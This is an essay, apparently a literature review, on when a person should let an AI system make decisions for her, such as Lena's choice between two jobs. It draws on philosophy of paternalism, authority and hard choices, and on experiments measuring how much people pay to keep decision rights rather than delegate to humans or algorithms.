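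*Autonomy Consequentialism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that promoters value autonomy just as much as their critics do. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Critics say that respect for his autonomy forbids this, but pushing him would let five people, rather than one, go on with the lives they want. The post does support rights against interference, on the ground that they have good effects. I agree that valuing autonomy highly isn't enough to rule out pushing him. A critic also needs the idea that a person's claim to autonomy limits what others may do to him, even to protect someone else's autonomy.

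It may be right to promote autonomy at one stage of life and to respect it at another. *Respect for Autonomy or Promotion of Autonomy* argues that policy should promote children's autonomy and respect that of adults. Promoting children's autonomy can mean making them do things they wouldn't have chosen, such as learning to think critically. This fits Darwall's broccoli example well. It also suggests that a school could reasonably stop its pupils from using an AI system for some decisions, so that they learn to make those decisions themselves, while an employment service that did this to Lena would be treating her like a child.

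### Conly's defence of paternalism

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), would allow much more interference with adults. She argues that autonomy isn't valuable enough to make up for what people lose through their own bad choices. In her view, we respect people's choices because we believe they reason well about their own lives, and psychologists have found that in many situations they don't. Information often doesn't help. People still start smoking despite decades of health warnings, though most smokers probably wish they never had. She would therefore have governments ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions, make people save more and control how much they can borrow.

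Conly's central example is a man about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he doesn't believe her warning, she will pull his arm away, and almost everyone would agree that she should. She thinks many ordinary choices are essentially similar, because people make them only because of an error and suffer badly for it. She can find no natural line between errors that justify interference and errors that don't, so she proposes weighing the benefits and drawbacks of interfering in each case, including the psychological burden on the people whose choices the law restricts.

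Conly also criticises nudges, such as placing healthy food at eye level. She calls them "the worst of both worlds" because they work through people's biases, which doesn't respect their ability to reason, and yet still let people smoke or run up debts. Covert steering that always worked would prevent such choices, but it still wouldn't respect people's ability to reason.

Conly might not want anyone to override Lena. She is concerned with choices that are gravely bad for people, which a loss of 0.6 points isn't. She also wants to help people reach their own goals, so by her reasoning a system that ranked jobs by life satisfaction should not turn down the hearing-aid firm for Lena. And because everyone reasons badly at times, Conly sees no reason to give one group power over the rest. She leaves the decisions to an elected government, whose authority the company that sells Lena's software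 does not have.

Several critics think Conly misunderstands respect. *Against Paternalism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, objects that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously, not just caring about their welfare. Conly could answer that letting the man drink the anti-freeze would be a strange kind of respect. But he doesn't want to drink anti-freeze, so stopping him gives him what he wants, which isn't true of stopping a smoker who knows the risks and enjoys smoking. Conly replies that knowledge comes in degrees, and that smokers or motorcyclists may know the figures without vividly imagining what could happen to them.

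This reply is dangerous because one could say it about almost any risk that other people choose to take. *Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* (2014) warns that Conly drifts towards imposing an ideal of the good life while claiming only to help people reach their own goals. It accepts that coercion may be justified where people endanger their health purely because of a cognitive error. But if we define "error" so broadly that nobody could knowingly accept a risk to their health, we have decided that health must come first. Dworkin's review lists people who put something else ahead of their health, including pregnant women who risk death for the chance of a healthy baby and cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility.

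Dworkin separately objects to the penalties that a law against selling cigarettes would need. He agrees with Conly that it is better to pursue the manufacturers than the smokers, but the state would still be jailing someone for supplying a product to adults who want it, because those adults make poor decisions. We can tell a reckless driver that he put others in danger, but it is much harder to see why someone deserves condemnation for being imprudent with his own life. Dworkin gives climbing Everest as an example of deliberate imprudence.

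Dworkin's most important criticism is that Conly assumes the only way to value liberty is to promote it. She argues that if liberty is part of happiness, the best way to promote it overall may sometimes be to restrict it in particular cases. Dworkin replies that one can also honour a value, and that her own examples, such as banning sugary drinks, promote health rather than liberty. If the state could restrict people's liberty only to give them more of it, far fewer of her laws would be justified.

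Dworkin thinks the state may sometimes interfere. But he points out that hospitals let competent patients refuse any treatment, even when refusing is bad for their health and overriding them would protect their autonomy. He doubts that a consequentialist like Conly can justify such a firm right. She could say that a fixed rule does more good than letting doctors look for exceptions. This defence is reasonable while doctors are bad at telling which refusals are mistakes, but it would become weaker if a machine could identify them reliably.

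## When does deciding for oneself matter more than deciding correctly?

A competent patient may refuse treatment against good advice, but few people think a walker should ignore a good map just to find her own way. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is consistent with both views. Raz called it the *service conception* because he thought an authority is legitimate only if it helps people act on reasons they already have.

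*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) identifies three conditions in Raz's theory of authority. First, a person must be able to act on her reasons better by following the authority than by judging for herself, which Raz called the *normal justification thesis*. Second, the authority must base its directives on those same reasons. Third, under the *independence condition*, acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself.

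Raz was thinking of bodies that impose duties, such as governments. Lena's system imposes none, but the conditions are still a good test of whether she should let its judgment replace hers.

### A better judge

Suppose Lena often has to say which of two savings plans will leave her with more money. She is right 70 times in 100 and the system is right 85 times. If their mistakes are independent, on average she and the system will disagree in 36 cases, and the system will be right in 25.5 of those. If she treats the two opinions as equally good and tosses a coin when they differ, she will be right 77.5 times. If she always follows the system, she will be right 85 times. This is why Raz held that a legitimate authority's directive *pre-empts* a person's own reasons, meaning that she lets it replace them instead of weighing it against them.

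*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI system's output should add to a person's reasons rather than pre-empt them. The arithmetic can support this too. Suppose that in eight of the 36 disagreements Lena knows something that nobody told the system, such as her plan to retire early, and that she is right in six of the eight. If she overrides the system only in those cases, she will be right 89 times. But if she merely feels surer in those eight cases and is right in two, she will be right only 81 times. So whether she should defer completely depends on how well she can tell when she is more likely than the system to be right.

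None of this helps with the independence condition, which applies even when following the system would give Lena a better answer. Kirby explains the condition by Raz's view that people are part authors of their own lives, which sometimes gives them a reason to decide for themselves even when someone else would decide better. Raz didn't think this covers every decision, and he regarded recognising when it is best to follow another's authority as a wise use of autonomy. But the condition doesn't specify which decisions Lena should keep.

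High stakes alone may not be enough reason for Lena to keep a decision. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) points out that people already let software trade shares, assess loans and drive cars. Kozlovski also rejects the idea that personal choices are special, arguing that if there were a correct answer about which job is ideal for someone, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the decision affects her personally. This argument is too quick, because Scanlon had a good reason to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, though he knew she would choose a better one. Still, not every personal decision is worth keeping, since Lena may be glad never to think about her savings.

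### Hard choices

If life satisfaction is all that matters to Lena, her choice of job is easy, since one job scores 7.6 and the other 7.0. The choice is harder if she also cares about the deaf children who would use the hearing aids. Each job is then better in one respect, and she may be unable to say that either is better overall.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that options like these can be *on a par*. They are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Her main argument for this possibility is the *small-improvement argument*, which Kozlovski illustrates with a choice between working as a musician and as an accountant:

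1. Neither job is better than the other overall.
2. The accountant's job with an extra $500 a year is better than the same job without it.
3. The improved accountant's job still isn't better than the musician's job.
4. If the two original jobs were equally good, any improvement to one of them would make it the better job.
5. So the two original jobs aren't equally good either.

The third step is the controversial one. Someone might object that one job is better and the person can't tell which, so $500 may not settle her doubts. Chang replies with a choice where ignorance seems impossible. A diner has tasted both the apple pie and the lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to her. She may find that neither does, and that adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. This is persuasive if people always know how much they like what they are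 eating, but they can be unsure even about that.

Others would say that the two jobs can't be compared at all. Chang (2002), in *Possibility of Parity*, answers with a *chaining argument*. Applied to Kozlovski's jobs, it starts with a musician's job so dull and badly paid that the accountant's job is plainly better, and improves it a little at a time until it is the original musician's job. It is hard to believe that one small step could turn two comparable jobs into jobs that nobody can compare. (A sceptic will notice that similar reasoning, one hair at a time, seems to prove that nobody is bald.)

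The baldness example also suggests a different explanation, that "better than" is vague and the two jobs are a borderline case. Chang rejects this as well. One defense of her view is that stipulating how many hairs count as bald would settle any borderline case, but stipulating that accountancy counts as "better" wouldn't help anyone choose a career.

If Chang is right, hard choices don't quite fit Raz's exception, which covers cases where the person should decide even though the system would judge better. When two jobs are on a par, neither is the correct answer, so the system can't be right more often than Lena. The system therefore fails Raz's first condition, and the independence condition isn't needed.

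It is unclear how many choices are like this. In the New Statesman (2021), Chang says that many choices between jobs, people to marry and even government policies are between options that are on a par. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) proposes testing whether a choice would still be difficult if the person knew everything relevant to it, including what she should care about. Nobody can apply this test to a career. Lena can't tell whether two jobs are on a par or she doesn't know enough about them, and better forecasts will probably show that some choices she thought were hard have a right answer.

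### Can software recognise a hard choice?

Goodman argues that parity sets a limit on AI that no technical progress will remove. Machine learning needs an *objective function*, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the function cannot express parity. The same problem affects proposals to have machines learn what people value by watching them choose. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, such a system infers that she likes pie at least as much as sorbet, and that she would therefore pick pie with cream over sorbet. If the two desserts are on a par for her, either inference may be wrong.

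Goodman is right about a system that ranks Lena's jobs by one score, but how engineers train a system doesn't by itself determine what it can tell its user. A language model whose training reduced everything to one number can still write that two jobs are good in different ways and that neither is better. Simpler programs can represent something like parity too. Suppose one job scores 8 for pay and 5 for free time, another scores 5 and 8, and Lena will say only that pay should count for between 40% and 60% of the total. At 40% the second job wins by 6.8 to 6.2, and at 60% the first wins by the same margin. Raising the first job's pay score to 8.1 doesn't change which job wins at either end, as in the small-improvement argument. The program could report that the answer depends on a weight Lena hasn't settled.

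Getting a system to do this reliably is harder. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents using standard optimisation methods to pursue several objectives at once can't identify such cases. Checking whether one option is better on every count isn't enough, because a choice can be easy even when neither option wins on every count. Nobody would agonise over a job that pays a dollar more a year for twice the hours, though it is better in one respect. Chang is more hopeful than Goodman. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says designers can fix the problem, at some expense, by teaching models to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people.

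### Why not toss a coin?

If neither job is better, Lena can't choose wrongly, so it seems pointless to insist that she choose for herself. She could toss a coin or let the system pick, and spend the week on something else.

Chang answers that a coin toss suits equally good options because no difference between them matters. When options are instead on a par, a person can *commit* to one of them. By putting her will behind something the job offers, such as its usefulness to deaf children, Lena gives herself a new reason to take it. She can also *drift*, by choosing a job without standing behind it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives Chang's example of marrying Harry, who is on a par with Tom and Dick. Committing to Harry makes him the best person for you to spend your life with. If you drift into the relationship, as many people do, he remains only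 on a par with the others.

Some people seem to think that tossing a coin fails to take a serious choice seriously. In studies that *Uncomfortable Decisions* cites, people were content to let a coin decide the order of authors on a paper or whether to go to the opera or the theatre, but were uncomfortable letting it decide which life to save. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities applies Chang's view to decisions about treating children, where relieving suffering and supporting life may conflict. It still makes sense to deliberate when the reasons don't settle the choice, because people who do so acknowledge what is special about each value at stake.

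But the coin objection has some force. Lena could toss a coin, take the job it picked, and then commit to it. Her commitment would come later than Chang would like, but it might be just as real. Many people commit to a town or a career they ended up in by accident. So parity is a better argument for committing to one's choices than for making every one of them unaided.

A machine that always breaks ties the same way is also a worse tie-breaker than a coin. Suppose a million people each face two jobs that are on a par, one better paid and one more useful to others. Coin tosses would send about half of them to each job. A system that always favoured pay would send them all to the better-paid job, and none of them could complain that their own job was the wrong one. This fits Chang's warning in Cherwell that forcing a ranking on such options distorts people's values, and that doing so at scale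 makes AI misaligned. Adding randomness to the system would remove the bias, but people still wouldn't have committed themselves to either job.

### Choices that change the chooser

Someone who has never had a child can't fully imagine what it will be like, and having one may change what she cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences *transformative*. *Uncomfortable Decisions*, which Paul wrote with the psychologist Paul Bloom, extends the point to careers. A person choosing between dentistry and music will come to care about whichever life she chooses and be glad she didn't choose the other. Suppose she would rate her happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist, but as a pianist she would add that a life devoted to music is far more satisfying. An AI that maximises happiness would pick dentistry. Paul thinks this choice may replace what the person cares about now,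 when she wanted a life that grows out of those concerns.

Paul's argument raises a doubt about Lena's figures. Both the people who reported 7.6 and those who reported 7.0 had already spent time in their jobs, which may have changed the standards by which they judged their lives. Lena has to choose before either job has changed her, and she can't use the gap of 0.6 to decide which set of standards to adopt.

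Bloom isn't persuaded, and thinks people would be comfortable with an AI's analysis as long as they made the final choice. If happiness is too narrow a measure, the system can also predict meaning and purpose. There is some evidence, for instance, that parents have less pleasure than people without children but find their lives more meaningful. He thinks anyone who chooses must eventually put the options on a common scale, even a man who tells his fiancée that he never weighed the alternatives. He also points out that people come to like whatever they have chosen, even between two identical cookies, so a choice isn't special just because it changes one's preferences.

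Bloom's last point seems right about cookies but less so about children, because a parent's new attachments affect nearly every later decision. His point about information is stronger. If Lena can't imagine the life ahead of her, she has no private knowledge that the system lacks, and reports from people who have lived that life are the best evidence she can get. So the fact that a choice would change someone is a poor reason for them to trust their imagination over the data, but a better reason for them to decide for themselves, after seeing the data, what kind of person to become. Changing firms within the same profession will rarely raise that question, while emigrating might.

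### Following a correct moral answer

Suppose Lena discovers a colleague has been inventing expenses, and asks an AI system whether to report him. It correctly tells her that she should. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that a person who simply accepts such an answer may know what is right without understanding why. Someone who understands can explain the answer in her own words and work out what would follow if the facts changed slightly. If Lena only has the verdict, she won't know what to do about a colleague who makes an honest mistake on his expenses. Hills also thinks that acting well includes doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

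Some evidence suggests that people who ask for moral advice care about the reasons as well as the verdict. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured but argued from the competing value. Another argued from the participant's own value but recommended the opposite option, and the third matched on both. When participants chose which adviser to ask, they most often picked the one that matched only their reasons. They did so in 40% of choices, 10 percentage points more than for the adviser that matched only their verdict.

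Participants may have liked hearing their own values used to support a conclusion they hadn't considered. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposite advice. The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks. The share who wanted no adviser at all, even one with the right values, rose from 12% for consulting one to 38% for letting one act for them.

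Lena can reasonably ask the system for an explanation so that she understands her own conduct, but wanting to understand is a poor reason to ignore a reliable answer when her mistakes will harm other people. If the system were right on 85 of 100 such questions and Lena on 70, she would get 15 more wrong by relying on her own judgment, and a colleague she wrongly accused would have every right to object.

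In practice, Lena could hardly know how often the system is right. She can eventually check a forecast about savings against what happened, but there is no similar record of correct moral answers. Testing the system against a panel of philosophers would measure only how often it agrees with them. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, added that the people subject to an authority must be able to know that it is legitimate, since otherwise their belief in it is haphazard. (Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that suggest otherwise.) On moral questions, checking the system's reasons may be Lena's only way to find out whether to trust it.

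### Values that form in the deciding

Goodman cites research suggesting that people often construct their preferences as they express them. For example, people give systematically different answers when asked to choose between two things than when asked to put a price on each, even where the answers should agree. Lena may have no settled view about how much free evenings matter compared with deaf children until she has to give up one of them, in which case even a very good system could not read off her view beforehand and apply it.

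This supports choosing less than it may seem to. If a person's preferences depend on how someone words the question, her choice may reflect the order of the options on a screen more than anything she has worked out. Bloom notes that people even come to prefer things they chose without knowing what they were. Deliberation in which Lena compares reasons and might change her mind seems to be the part worth protecting, and a system could help by asking her the same question in several ways.

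The argument is more convincing for communities. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) consider letting an AI that perfectly understood human values choose which questions scientists should study. They argue that even if the AI chose correctly, it would bypass the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about. They compare this to an election whose winner an AI could predict with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner couldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

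The comparison combines two different losses. If the AI made its forecast on the eve of the vote, citizens would already have argued and made up their minds, so cancelling the vote would take away only their right to decide the matter. If it made the forecast a year earlier and the authorities cancelled both the campaign and the vote, many citizens would also never form the views it attributed to them. The first loss matters even if people's values are fixed, while the second occurs only if deliberation forms those values.

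Goodman gives a case where a community can't leave the decision to engineers. Suppose a city wants a hiring system that treats men and women fairly. It could require that a given score mean the same chance of being a good candidate for either sex. It could also require that men and women have the same average score among good candidates, and also among poor ones. Researchers have shown that a system generally can't meet all these conditions at once. Goodman concludes that the definitions of fairness are on a par and that people must commit to one. That doesn't follow, since two definitions can conflict even if one is better. But the city's residents may still have a claim to take part in the decision, because they will have to live under whichever definition the city adopts.

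Deliberation takes a lot of time and effort, and it often goes badly. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can be biased, and that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from those affected. An AI that consulted the public's preferences might well be an improvement on a closed committee. They welcome proposals from such systems and would delegate many routine choices, provided people set the standards, can state their reasons for what they adopt, and keep real authority to reject a proposal.

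### If a model could predict the commitment

The most troublesome objection to much of this is that a good enough model could predict what a person would decide after deliberating. It might predict that Lena would commit to the hearing-aid firm after a month of thought and still be glad five years later. It could then accept the job for her today and save her the month.

Chang accepts that machines may predict how people would commit, but she argues that if nobody actually commits, the machine's values will diverge from the person's. Lena's friends may be certain that she would promise to help Jonas move house if he asked, but she owes him nothing until she does. In the same way, a forecast that she would commit to the hearing-aid job doesn't commit her to it. She would start work on Monday without having committed to the job, although she could still do so.

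Predictions of later satisfaction have a different weakness, because the choice itself can make them come true. If Lena would end up equally glad to be a dentist or a pianist, whichever she became, the system could correctly predict that she will be happy with the career it picks. But that prediction gives her no reason to prefer either life.

The objection is stronger when a person's values are stable and she has only to apply them. Nobody needs to form new values to renew a house insurance policy, and a prediction of what Lena would choose may be all she wants. A prediction may also be the best available option for a patient who can no longer decide. Lena, however, can still think about the jobs, so the system could show her its forecast and let her challenge it. If she expected to choose the money and learns that people like her usually choose the children, she may discover that she agrees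 with them, or that she would rather be an exception.

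## What do people give up to keep a decision, and which do they keep?

Some people would be glad to have a system accept the job they were going to choose anyway, while others would insist on choosing it themselves. Economists measure how strongly people feel about this by what they will give up to keep a *decision right*, the recognised power to make a particular choice. The amount someone gives up in expected results is her *control premium*. This premium is hard to measure because a person who refuses to delegate may simply expect to decide better than anyone else would.

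### Separating control from money

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to get round this problem. One participant, the *principal*, starts with the right to run a project and can pass it to another, the *agent*. Whoever ends up with that right chooses one of two versions of the project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs points, which are worth money. The principal usually earns a bit more from one version and the agent from the other.

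In one of the ten games, the principal earns 220 points if her preferred version succeeds, 190 if the agent's version does, and 100 if the project fails. She then makes two decisions.

1. She chooses her own effort in case she keeps the right. An effort of 60 costs her 36 points, so she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, which averages 136.
2. She names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the right, without knowing what effort the agent has chosen. If the agent's effort is at least that high, the agent gets the right and pays for the effort. Otherwise she keeps it.

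If she cares only about her average earnings, she should name 40. Handing over would then give her at worst a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which averages 136, the same as she can expect to earn by herself. If she holds out for 60 instead, she turns down some agents who would earn her nearly 18 points more than that on average.

The principal has no reason to misstate her number, because it affects only whether she delegates, not how hard the agent works. For the same reason, it doesn't matter how hard she expects the agent to work.

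But averages don't account for the principal's attitude to risk, and she may also care what the agent earns. So in the second part of the experiment, the researchers turned each principal's decisions into pairs of lotteries. One lottery in each pair had the odds and payoffs of keeping control, and the other had those of delegating at the lowest effort she would accept. They shuffled the lotteries, didn't tell her where they came from, and asked for the smallest certain payment she would take in place of each. A computer then drew a payment at random. She received it if it was at least as high as her answer and played the lottery if it wasn't, so it was in her interest to answer honestly.

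The principal had already shown that she was indifferent between keeping control and delegating at that effort. If she now values the delegation lottery at 150 points and the control lottery at only 130, something besides the lotteries must have made up the difference when she was deciding whether to delegate. Bartling and colleagues attribute it to the decision right:

value of the control lottery + value of the decision right = value of the delegation lottery

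In this invented example, the decision right is worth 20 points. In the experiment, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries on average. The premium was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%. It roughly doubled when the researchers doubled all the payoffs, so people weren't just giving up a small fixed sum to be in charge. The method can't separate liking control from disliking being subject to the agent's decision, because a principal who delegates loses control and becomes subject to that decision at the same time.

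### What do people like about control?

The premium was smaller in the games where the principal's and agent's interests conflicted most. Power over the agent would be most useful in those games, so this is evidence against the idea that the premium comes from a wish for power.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested the motive more directly in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They estimated the premium in the original Swiss study at 27 points, using data from its published 2014 version, and then ran the experiment in France and Japan in three versions. The first had a human agent, as before. In the second, a computer program replaced the agent, so the principal had no power over another person and could not be affected by anyone else's decisions. In the third, the program made the decisions but a passive person received the agent's payoffs, so the principal could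 still have power over someone.

In the second version, which involved no other person, the premium was 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues call the motive behind it *self-reliance*, the desire to carry out one's own decision. Adding a person to have power over or to be independent of did not change the premium significantly at the usual 5% level.

This suggests that people will pay to keep a decision even when the alternative is a machine, but "self-reliance" is a label for whatever reasons remain when no other person is involved. The program was also nothing like an AI adviser, because it set its effort at random, though extra sessions suggested that dislike of randomness didn't explain why people paid. Ferreira and colleagues discuss a differently designed experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people did pay for independence, but neither study found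 that people paid for power.

*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) uses a simpler method. The researchers had each of 1,422 people choose between lotteries, and used those choices to construct two lotteries that the person liked equally. They then measured how much the person would pay to choose between those two herself instead of having someone else choose for her. Because she likes both equally, choosing can't get her a better lottery.

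On average, people paid 5% of what the lotteries were worth to choose, but they differed widely. Just over half (53.8%) paid to choose, giving up 14% on average. Another 19.1% wouldn't pay either way, and the remaining 27.1% paid an average of 9% *not* to choose.

When a coin toss replaced the human delegate, the average premium fell by half. But in France and Japan, replacing the human agent with a program didn't clearly reduce the premium. This may be because the program also determined how likely the project was to succeed, whereas the coin only picked between two equally good lotteries.

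### When the alternative is an algorithm

An experiment in London came closer to Lena's situation, because participants knew how good the machine was. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, asked 50 people to pick the "better" of two shapes in each round. In some rounds a correct choice won £10, and in others a wrong choice lost £10. No rule made any shape better, so everyone was right half the time and could expect £5 from a round with a £10 prize. Later, participants could let an algorithm choose for them. The algorithm was different in each round, and the screen showed its success rate and fee.

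Someone who only wanted money would have delegated whenever the algorithm offered more than £5 on average after its fee. In the rounds with a prize, participants were as likely to delegate as to decide themselves only when it offered £8.15. Overconfidence explained part of the gap, since participants thought they were right 57% of the time on average. After allowing for each person's own estimate, the researchers put the control premium at £2.50 in the rounds with a prize and £3.53 in the rounds with a possible loss. When delegating was the better option, people still kept the decision nearly half the time. When keeping the decision was better, they delegated only about 5% of the time.

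People actually lost less, about 70p a round, because many of the algorithms on offer were either poor or so good that people did delegate to them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knew they were losing money, because participants estimated quite accurately how often they had delegated correctly. That isn't conclusive, since a person can know that she gets about a quarter of these decisions wrong without realising that her usual mistake is to delegate too little.

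Researchers often explain reluctance to let machines decide by *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still does better than people. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) offered the same participants an AI agent and a human agent in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants made too little use of both, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If distrust of machines were their main reason for refusing to delegate, they should have preferred the human agent, so the results better fit a general wish to keep decisions. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) also disputes that people hesitate by default to use machine decisions. Its three experiments, with 841 participants,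 concerned money and romance.

People's willingness to delegate also depends on the algorithm's goal. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a project summary from a Swiss research institute, describes an experiment in which most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it maximised the average payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to an algorithm designed to choose as they would, based on their earlier choices. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices wasn't the main reason.

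Participants may have preferred the algorithm that maximises payoffs because it might do better than they would, whereas one that copies their choices offers them little except saved time. Some may also have disliked a machine working out what they were like. If the result carries over to jobs, Lena might prefer delegating to a system advertised as finding better jobs than she would over one advertised as predicting which job she would pick.

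### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

A larger experiment with a language model seems at first to show a preference for control. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three over coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined it. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model. The *adviser* suggested a move, the *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted, and the *delegate* moved for the player. Players could always ignore the AI and act for themselves.

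44% of participants said they preferred the adviser, and only 19% preferred the delegate. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when players had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than human proposals in all three games, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to trading much as people do without help.

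Players who preferred the adviser may have believed they would earn more with it, so we can't conclude that they knowingly accepted lower earnings to keep control. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues could largely rule out this explanation, because they showed people each algorithm's success rate and asked them how good they thought they were themselves. The three kinds of help also differed in more than control. Playing with an adviser may teach someone the game, and it is probably more fun than watching a program play.

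It is also unclear how much a player lost by preferring the adviser, because much of the benefit of delegating went to other people. When some players used the delegate, those who acted without help gained 21.6% more. The evidence that delegating made the player herself better off was only suggestive. So a player who cared only about her own earnings might have given up very little by avoiding the delegate, even if her group lost a lot.

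To isolate how much players valued control, the researchers would have had to tell them what each kind of help would earn them and find out how much extra pay would persuade them to switch to the delegate. Even that figure would partly reflect how much they enjoyed playing. The experiment is better evidence about how people use good advice than about how much they value control.

### Which tasks would people hand over?

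In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday tasks, five from each of nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from every area and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if the system could do the whole task.

| Area of life | Average answer (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
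| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The averages for each area are within half a point of one another, except in mental health, where 31.8% wanted the AI to do nothing. People disagreed much more within an area. In personal finance, for example, 18.7% wanted the AI to do none of the task and 17.0% wanted it to do everything. So a designer who knows only that a decision is about money knows little about whether a particular user wants to make it.

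Wheeler and colleagues then examined which answers were linked to wanting more automation, holding the other answers and the area of life constant. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest link. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with 0.473 points more on the automation scale, so the most trusting people wanted about 1.9 points more automation than the least trusting. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with 0.077 points less, a difference of about 0.3 points between the most and least worried.

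The survey doesn't establish that people keep decisions mainly because they doubt the machine, or that the value of doing things for oneself is a minor concern. The link with trust could partly run the other way, since someone who wants to be rid of a task may talk herself into trusting the machine. The model also held constant how far people wanted the AI to take the lead in a shared task. Anyone who wants to stay in charge would presumably give a low answer to that question, which leaves less for worry about fulfilment to explain.

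Effects on identity had no clear link with automation (0.012, which could easily be chance). This is only weak evidence against the view that people keep the decisions that make them who they are, because the question was about how far the *results* of a task affected a person's long-term well-being or identity, not whether doing the task herself did. Lena could say that her choice of job will greatly affect her identity whether or not she thinks it matters who makes that choice. The question also combined identity with well-being, and a person may want the most accurate machine she can find for decisions that affect her well-being.

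People often wanted a mixture of help and delegation. Of the usable written answers from people open to some automation, 66.2% included a request for the AI to help or work alongside them, 48.0% included a request for it to carry out the task, and 25.6% included both. One person wanted it to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues present such answers as a preference for *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Yet only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted, but the figure is little evidence that most people think about it unprompted.

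People won't necessarily pay the most for automation where they want it most. The typical respondent would make a one-time payment of $15 for an AI service at work, where the desire for automation was below average, and $5 for one for travel, where it was highest. People may be happy to hand over booking a trip even though doing it themselves takes little effort.

The survey questions were hypothetical, and the respondents already used AI; 61.9% of them had a positive attitude to it. Respondents gave up nothing by saying they wanted to keep a task, so the survey, unlike the laboratory experiments, can't measure how much they would give up to keep it.

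### Workers and people who already delegate

Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. They may want this to protect their jobs rather than because they value the tasks for their own sake. An accountant who hands over most of her work, for example, may reasonably fear that her employer will stop paying her to do the rest.

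People who have already handed work to an agent seem to worry about different things. Ma and colleagues analysed Reddit posts by OpenClaw users. Users' experience met the value at stake in 77.3% of posts about a group of values that combined autonomy with welfare and calm, but in only 35.3% of posts about keeping track of what the agent used up, such as money or usage allowances.

The posts don't refute the surveys, since people who strongly wanted to keep their tasks probably wouldn't have installed the agent. They suggest that people can give up the work without feeling that they have lost control of their lives, as long as they can limit what the agent spends and can access. But "autonomy" in a post about software may mean little more than that the agent did what its user wanted, so the figures are weak evidence about whether these users control their own lives.

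### Being spared a choice

More than a quarter of the people in Freundt and colleagues' experiment paid to avoid choosing, although nothing unpleasant was at stake. They may have wanted to save effort or avoid blaming themselves for a bad result. Freundt and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which some people preferred to leave a choice between lotteries to a random device, even at a cost.

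People seem to find choosing less attractive when things may go badly. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020), 79 students played salespeople in a computer simulation. One simulated manager let them decide, while the other told them which option to pick and made them repeat the round until they obeyed. The results were random and equally good under both managers, but the students didn't know this. They were more satisfied with a gain when they had made the choice, but no more satisfied with a loss. In a second experiment, with cards, participants preferred to choose when they could only gain. When choosing cost them a lot or exposed them to losses, most gave it up for better pay.

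In London, by contrast, people paid as much to keep control over losses as over gains, possibly because they didn't see the results of their later choices and so had little chance to regret them. The students saw each result straight after the decision. Like the students, Lena will see the result of her decision, because she will be doing the job every day.

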